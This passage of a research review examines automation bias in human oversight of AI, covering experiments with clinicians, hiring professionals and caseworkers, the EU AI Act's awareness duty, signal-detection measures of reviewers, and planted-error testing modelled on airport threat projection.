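| Wrong | Right | 7.0% | 24% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.1% | 62% |

Clinicians accepted nearly all the corrections they needed and rejected about three-quarters of the bad advice that might have misled them. Some of the 24% they accepted may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since people reading a difficult scan twice don't always give the same answer. But none of the clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they are prone to accepting bad advice is a poor way to find out.

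The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a mistaken one after correct advice 29 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice.

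### Problems that the AI fails to flag

AI can also make reviewers more likely to miss problems that it fails to flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined the same 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers tested only ten people and deliberately included many AI errors.

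### Professionals who oversee hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would stop an AI from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre led the experiment, which involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

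The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a fair AI, advice from a generic AI or no advice. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

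Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians.

Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject useful automated advice, rather than automation bias. Neither label fully describes the result. The professionals gave the advice little weight, but they gave good and bad advice the same weight, which was enough for the discrimination to affect their decisions.

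Money may also have influenced the professionals' decisions. The generic models predicted performance somewhat more accurately than the fair ones, so professionals who ignored the warning weren't necessarily careless. In follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

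### Rejecting correct advice

A reviewer who distrusts everything the system produces will stop its errors but also reject its correct answers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

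Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in which 50 American doctors worked on complex written cases. All of them could use ordinary reference material, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. According to Sánchez, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped the doctors so little. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression.

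People also ignore systems that have raised false alarms, sometimes with good reason. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who later did so found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who learned to ignore the alerts would usually be right, but about one in eight of the ignored alerts would be true.

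If a countermeasure such as a warning makes reviewers reject more wrong recommendations, they may have become better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, or merely more suspicious of all of them. Researchers can tell which only if they also test reviewers on correct recommendations.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), according to the abstract in The Living Library. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, as most reviewers' work does.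 The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The knee-scan experiment is an exception to this last pattern. The AI was right in about 91% of readings and the clinicians alone in 87%, but together they reached 96%. They did better together because they often erred on different scans and the clinicians could recognise many of the AI's errors.

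The meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to MIT Sloan, so it provides little evidence about people working with current models. As models improve, the AI alone will outperform the person alone on more tasks, and human involvement lowered performance on tasks of that kind. Lower average accuracy isn't a sufficient reason to remove the reviewer, because it counts every error equally. A reviewer who catches one fatal insulin dose may be worth having even if they introduce several small mistakes. But an organisation that makes this argument needs evidence that its reviewers catch the serious errors.

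### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

More experienced reviewers are usually better at resisting wrong AI output. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the beginners when the AI was wrong, though they still got more than half of those cases wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias were about one-eleventh as high among the more senior trainees, but the small sample makes that figure very uncertain. Less experienced people also gain the most from good advice. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians who did not specialise in sports medicine improved from 79.0% to 95.5% with the AI, while the specialists improved only from 96.5% to 98.2%. A rule barring beginners from using AI would therefore protect them from its errors but also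 remove most of its benefit.

Reliability has an awkward effect. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model can therefore make its reviewers worse. It may still be safer overall, as two invented cases illustrate:

- The AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers miss a quarter of its errors: 0.10 × 0.25 = 25 wrong decisions per 1,000.
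- The AI is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers miss four-fifths of its errors: 0.01 × 0.80 = 8 wrong decisions per 1,000.

The second arrangement harms fewer people, although its reviewers do very little. Each of the ten people the better AI gets wrong has only a one-in-five chance that the reviewer will notice.

The timing of errors may also matter. Dratsch and colleagues put ten correct suggestions first because they expected early success to build trust, but they had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so the experiment can't isolate the effect. Many workplaces follow the same sequence without planning it. The tool does well on familiar cases in a pilot project, and the difficult cases arrive after reviewers have become less vigilant.

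In *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias occurred at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but under time pressure the experts' biased estimates were further from the truth. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, the problem arises when other tasks compete for attention, so a caseworker who is also answering the telephone may be more prone to it than one who is only hurried.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers are therefore likely to accept more errors when their screen makes rejecting an output harder than accepting it.

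In a second flight-simulation study, published in 2000, however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It matters what people are held accountable for, because a manager who asks caseworkers to explain every override, but never an acceptance, is holding them accountable for disagreeing with the system.

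Part of the problem also arises with human advice. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's conclusion could be misled in a similar way.

### Which countermeasures worked

Researchers have proposed many more countermeasures than they have tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of reviews, found that the reviews mostly presented countermeasures as recommendations or design principles, without synthesizing evidence on whether these worked.

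Asking people to reach their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A reviewer who has already decided has a reason to notice when the recommendation differs. However, a reviewer who works through each case unaided saves little time by having the AI. An organisation under pressure might soon let reviewers enter a quick guess instead, which the software would accept but which would not give them much of an opinion to defend.

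The best recent evidence on showing reviewers an AI's uncertainty comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

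This is encouraging, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The light also depends on the three models detecting the error. If they all make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green, and a doctor may trust the wrong answer more than before.

General warnings, which don't identify which answers are wrong, have worked less well. In the knee-scan experiment, the researchers had shown clinicians examples of the AI's errors and told them not to rely on it completely. The clinicians also saw the AI's confidence for each diagnosis, but they still accepted about a quarter of the bad advice that contradicted their own correct reading. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was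 unreliable.

The knee-scan researchers found a range of AI outputs that were more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Using the existing readings rather than a new trial, they estimated that hiding these outputs would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. Another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding poor predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but showing everything was better when the AI was more accurate.

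An explanation showing that an AI has relied on the wrong thing may not stop a reviewer from being misled by its advice. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, 572 clinicians in 13 US states assessed nine cases of hospital patients, some with advice from deliberately biased AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some of the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased advice seriously reduced the clinicians' accuracy and that the explanations did not help them recover.

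*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the AI's output took much less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the payslip behind an income figure meets that condition, but fluent reasoning about a rare disease probably doesn't, because the doctor would have to redo the diagnosis to check it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers. When participants got explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, by 0.30 standard deviations, although the range of uncertainty included zero. No study had varied only the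 feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

The result is still plausible, because people can't learn when to trust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. For the same reason, experience in a job may not be enough. A radiologist may eventually hear about a missed cancer, but a caseworker who wrongly refuses housing support might never hear of the applicant again.

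**Training.** The trial in Pakistan shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong AI output after 20 hours of AI training. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, if at all. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify targets in a hypothetical scenario, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but it also selects them and gives them military training, and the researchers accept that they cannot prove what caused the difference.

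### Skill loss after long use

A reviewer needs enough skill to recognise a wrong answer, and regular use of AI might erode that skill. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

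If the AI caused the whole difference, it lowered these doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth within months. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had just become less watchful when no system was marking the screen, or whether either effect would last. In a separate randomised trial, the detection rate was 40.4% without AI and 54.8% with it. A drop in unaided detection is therefore a danger in procedures where the AI is unavailable or wrong.

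### How far the experiments carry over to daily work

Most experiments include far more AI errors than reviewers would see in normal use. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms and three of six diagnostic cases, and a hospital would soon stop using a product that failed so often. Researchers include this many errors because they need enough of them to measure in a short experiment. In daily work, errors are rarer, but long runs of correct advice could make the next error harder to notice. The share of errors that reviewers miss in daily work could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiments.

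The studies also differ in their participants and stakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. This is a fair criticism of experiments in which online workers guess whether a defendant will reoffend, but it doesn't invalidate the mammogram experiment or the trial in Pakistan, where doctors did recognisably medical work and were badly misled.

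AI support looks better overall in large trials in real clinics. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. It should have been higher with AI if radiologists had been overlooking many cancers that the AI failed to mark. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because of the AI, but screening with AI support found enough others to make up for them.

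Evidence about language models in real clinics is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against automation bias, because a doctor could follow the chatbot in a few cases where it was wrong without leaving any pattern in the notes.

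Results in actual practice aren't always better than in the laboratory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they received a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. A test in the first month might have missed that drift. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

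## Whether the rules reduce automation bias, and how to test it

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers only to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. In the experiments, doctors still followed wrong advice after training or warnings, so awareness alone is a weak defence.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The legislative history does little to explain why lawmakers named this bias and not others, such as the tendency to reject good automated advice. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament cited experiments on excessive trust in AI and called for safer design as well as training, but the Act's final preamble has no such passage.

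### What a duty of awareness requires

The provider of the housing tool could put a line on the login page telling caseworkers that people tend to trust computers too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as requiring only a notice like this. They argue for a stricter reading, under which the provider has to take measures that make the bias less likely. Their reason is that Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a provider that never checks whether its warning changed anything has not done enough.

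The structure of the article supports their case, because the list that contains the awareness duty exists "for the purpose of implementing" the general duty of effective oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor also ties effectiveness to results, using the term for human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). A provider could reply that lawmakers could have written "prevent" but chose "remain aware". Until a court rules, a provider trying to save money would print a warning without testing it, though testing would be more cautious.

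### Who controls the causes

The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the city controls how many files a caseworker handles, how tired they get and whether a manager questions their overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier list all of these among the likely causes of automation bias, yet the Act mentions the bias only in the article addressed to providers. Article 26 requires the city to appoint people with competence, training and support, but does not specify what the support should protect them against.

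Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that the city would also have to make caseworkers aware of the bias as far as the city controls its causes. Even then, the literal wording would not cover halving the caseload, which might reduce the bias more than any training course but would not make anyone more aware of it.

Aviation law has an example of a direct rule. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to prevent their performance from declining. It adds that little is known about how performance changes over those minutes, so the limit may be too short or too long. But an inspector can enforce the limit by timing the sessions, which is not possible with a requirement for "necessary support".

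The awareness duty does not apply to tools that are exempt from the high-risk class. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that a provider claiming the exemption should still have to check the tool against that duty first. They note that whether this would protect anyone is an open empirical question.

### Proving bias after the event

Suppose an applicant proves that the city wrongly refused them housing support, and that the caseworker signed the tool's recommendation. The caseworker may have trusted the tool too much, misread a payslip, or checked the file carefully and made the same mistake as the tool. No one can tell from a single decision which explanation is right. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating the city's working conditions for a lawsuit would cost too much.

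They regard expert testimony as the only workable method for now. A psychologist could examine what the provider told caseworkers about automation bias and check the time stamps in the log. If the log shows 300 approvals in a day at 20 seconds each, the expert can say that careful review was impossible. That is good evidence about how the review was set up, but it does not prove why a particular caseworker signed a particular refusal.

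Sometimes it isn't clear whether the output was wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring tool sets its own fairness benchmark, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%, which misses the benchmark, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has also relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If a reviewer approves the shortlist, calling that automation bias assumes the shortlist was unfair. This problem is much smaller when the error is a wrong income figure.

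Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the *SCHUFA* judgment, a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act and the reviewer is fully aware of automation bias.

### The risk of overcorrection

A provider worried about fines could design its tool to make reviewers suspicious, for example by displaying doubts about its own output. Caseworkers would then accept fewer wrong recommendations but overturn more correct ones. The provider would look compliant, but the city would have to deal with the extra mistakes, and some applicants would lose support they were entitled to and possibly their homes. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that lawmakers may have accepted such mistakes so that humans would keep making the decisions.

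Constant doubt can also wear off. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* describes airport screeners working with an automated explosives detector. When the detector had a false-alarm rate of 20% and only three in ten alarms were real, they ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

For these reasons, Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than over-reliance. The required measures could then change with the evidence, without an amendment to the Act. Their "gold standard" is an empirical test of each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to require such costly tests for every high-risk system. Their fallback is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

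The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, but its wording is not public. If the standard referred to research, a provider could cite the studies that suit its product, because the findings conflict. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to respond by closely examining who the experts are and who pays them.

### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, place the possible tests on a scale from simple checklists to experiments with real reviewers. An auditor could quickly complete a checklist on overtrust warnings, training and stop buttons, and reuse it at many companies. But an office that has never caught an error could still answer yes to every item. Adding items, such as required skills or maximum shift lengths, doesn't solve this, and there is no natural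 point at which to stop.

Checklists are still useful while developers are building a system. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into a toolkit of guiding questions for developers of hiring tools. These questions can reveal early that a developer lacks information about the general-purpose model inside its product. The team leaves empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work.

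In an empirical test, reviewers use the system for a set period while researchers record whether the reviewers notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and replace wrong outputs with correct ones. Researchers can also compare two screen designs or two ways of organising the work. These studies need people who know how to run them. The results may not apply to other offices, and a new model or new staff may make them obsolete.

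Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test, which would be used where the checklist does not give a clear enough result. That condition seems likely to trigger too few tests, because a checklist will usually show clearly whether training took place. The seriousness of a missed error would be a better reason to test. The effort involved is also easy to overestimate. A two-hour session for 40 caseworkers takes 80 hours of staff time, plus the work of preparing the cases, which is modest for a tool that affects whether people can pay their rent.

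Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", since a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible. But small companies may avoid AI altogether if they can't tell what the law requires.

### Measuring a reviewer with signal detection

Counting the errors people catch isn't enough to test whether the rules reduce automation bias, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch them all. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to this problem. Psychologists use the theory to measure how well people can distinguish two things separately from how readily they report a problem.

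Treat a wrong AI output as the signal. H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is 0 for a reviewer who flags right and wrong outputs equally often, and it rises as the reviewer gets better at telling them apart. The criterion measures how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before flagging an output. A high positive value means the reviewer flags few outputs.

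Suppose the housing tool produces 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A careful caseworker flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones:

d′ = 0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.90

c = −½(0.253 − 1.645) ≈ 0.70

After some months, the same caseworker has come to trust the tool. They can tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as before, but they now flag only 30% of the wrong ones. With d′ still at 1.90, F must be about 0.008.

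| | Careful | More trusting |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.05 | About 0.008 |
| d′ | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| c | 0.70 | 1.47 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs let through | 20 | 35 |
| Correct outputs flagged | About 48 | About 7 |
| Share of all outputs flagged | 7.8% | 2.2% |

A low override rate does not show that the AI is accurate. When the rate falls from 7.8% to 2.2%, the tool is exactly as bad as before and 15 more errors get through, but a manager who sees only the rate might conclude that the tool has improved. A perfect reviewer would make the same 22 overrides if the tool were wrong only 22 times. We can conclude little from a high rate either, because a caseworker who flagged 78 files at random would catch about four of the 50 errors.

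Whether the city should prefer the careful or the trusting caseworker depends on what a flag does. If each flag reverses the recommendation, the careful caseworker leaves 20 + 48 = 68 wrong decisions and the trusting one leaves 42. Having no reviewer would leave 50, so careful review would do harm. If a flag only sends the file to a colleague for a second look, the careful caseworker catches 15 more errors but requires about 55 more second looks, which is worthwhile when someone could lose their home because of an error. The city has to decide what a flag does before it sets a pass mark.

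*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones, so that false alarms can be scored as well as caught errors. For the caseworkers, the test could include a correct approval for someone whose payslips look odd at first.

The two measures can point to different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates noticing the cues that something is wrong from interpreting them, and lists the perceived downsides of intervening among the influences on interpretation. A caseworker with a low d′ may need better documents on the screen or more knowledge of the tool. One with a high c may see the problem but keep quiet because the manager queries every override, in which case training would not help.

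An office that measured only accuracy could miss such a change. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. These participants needed less evidence than people without AI to say the theme was there, although neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their threshold for saying the theme was there was no different. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation.

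This experiment is only indirect evidence about oversight, because a hit meant correctly spotting a theme, not catching an AI error. A lower threshold for saying yes wasn't clearly worse, because people without AI were very reluctant to say yes.

### How many planted errors a test needs

The city can't calculate H from ordinary work because it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong, so it has to plant some errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes human oversight as a procedure in which someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error and checks whether it is found. The protocol also compares neutral conditions with an explicit request for an audit. The same comparison would show whether the caseworkers catch errors only when told to look for them. If so, they will catch few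 in ordinary work.

Small tests give vague answers. If a caseworker's true H is 0.60 and the test contains 20 planted errors, the standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors it falls to about 5 points. The city could learn more by pooling its results. Forty caseworkers with 20 errors each make 800, and the standard error for the office as a whole is then below 2 points, provided that the caseworkers don't differ much and don't all stumble over the same few cases.

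If a caseworker catches every error, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of errors there were to catch. A caseworker who catches 20 out of 20 then gets H = 20.5 / 21 ≈ 0.976 and z(H) ≈ 1.98.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have tested screeners this way for years while they inspect real passengers' bags. X-ray machines add stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of a small share of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The method gives screeners practice with threats they almost never see, which matters because people are more likely to miss rare targets. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the projected items must have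 extra training.

The best evidence on whether the scores mean anything comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1,199,838 projected threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A common minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups, but a test with consequences for an individual should reach at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9.

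| Reliability | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 images per half-year, which was often enough to compare groups but not to single out one person with much confidence. The number of images needed rose with the screeners' scores, because once nearly everyone catches nine out of ten, it takes many more images to tell them apart. The screeners may have become better at the job or more familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell which, and they advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

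They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. Planted errors can therefore distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones while overstating how well all of them catch real errors.

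One reason may be that some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose objects in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. A benefits office could make the same mistake by planting incomes that no real tool would produce.

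The airport data also contain no usable false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c. Some high scorers may just have been more willing to press the button.

The method would suit a benefits office fairly well. If the software planted errors in 3% of recommendations, a caseworker handling 40 files a day would see 100 planted errors in about four months. The software would have to intercept each one before a letter went out, just as the airport system removes the fictional bomb. Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume a bag is safe when told that no threat was planted, and a caseworker could make the same mistake with a file.

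Two differences limit the comparison. The machines in the airport study had no automated explosives detection, so the screeners did the searching themselves instead of checking a computer's conclusion. They also knew what kinds of object to look for. Planted errors can cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and nobody at the drug company had thought that its tool might misjudge the packaging site.

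### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, considers the whole approach mistaken. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms, and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption. People defer to bad advice and often override good advice. American judges, for instance, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

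In Green's view, a safeguard that doesn't work is worse than none, because it makes a flawed tool acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that a risk assessment called COMPAS might be inaccurate and unfair, but still allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does raises all the court's original concerns.

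The other half of the argument is about blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the technology immediately blamed the people who had used it, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the officers investigated badly, but nobody should have bought a tool that requires reviewers to reject 96 of every 100 matches.

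The AI Act's fines apply only to organisations, but a city could still discipline a caseworker who signed a wrong refusal, and tell the newspapers that a trained official had made the decision.

Green proposes a two-stage process that puts the burden of justification on the institution, rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on it. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only where research shows that it improves their decisions. The agency would also need experimental evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, gathered first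 with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would have to keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

One reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and define its effectiveness accordingly. In Langer and colleagues' summary of this approach, the design includes the technology, the choice and training of reviewers, and their working conditions. Green accepts that better design can help, through promising methods such as having people decide before they see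 the recommendation, but doubts that it can fully solve the problem. Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one, and that agencies buy algorithms because they predict better than staff.

That last point is too general, since the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment caught many errors made by an AI that was more accurate than they were.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that oversight is unreliable but looks for the cause in relationships. A caseworker who can ask a colleague about a strange recommendation, or report it to the developers, is in a better position than one working alone. AI may make such conversations rarer, because a confident answer removes the reason to ask. The essay is theoretical and reports no measurements, but researchers could test the idea by planting errors in the AI's recommendations and comparing how often caseworkers catch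 them with and without permission to consult each other.

Green's proposal also has difficulties. A council can approve a bad tool, and its approval would give the tool more legitimacy than any caseworker's signature. But most of the objections don't undermine the requirement for evidence before adoption, because defenders of human oversight need that evidence as much as its critics do. The requirement also makes the organisation that chose the tool pay for the test.

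### Financial regulators' doubts about AI agents

In 2026 financial regulators reached a similar view for a different reason: the number of actions that AI agents can take. In a summary of its February roundtables with firms, the Bank of England (2026) recorded that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a meeting the same month, noted that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained".

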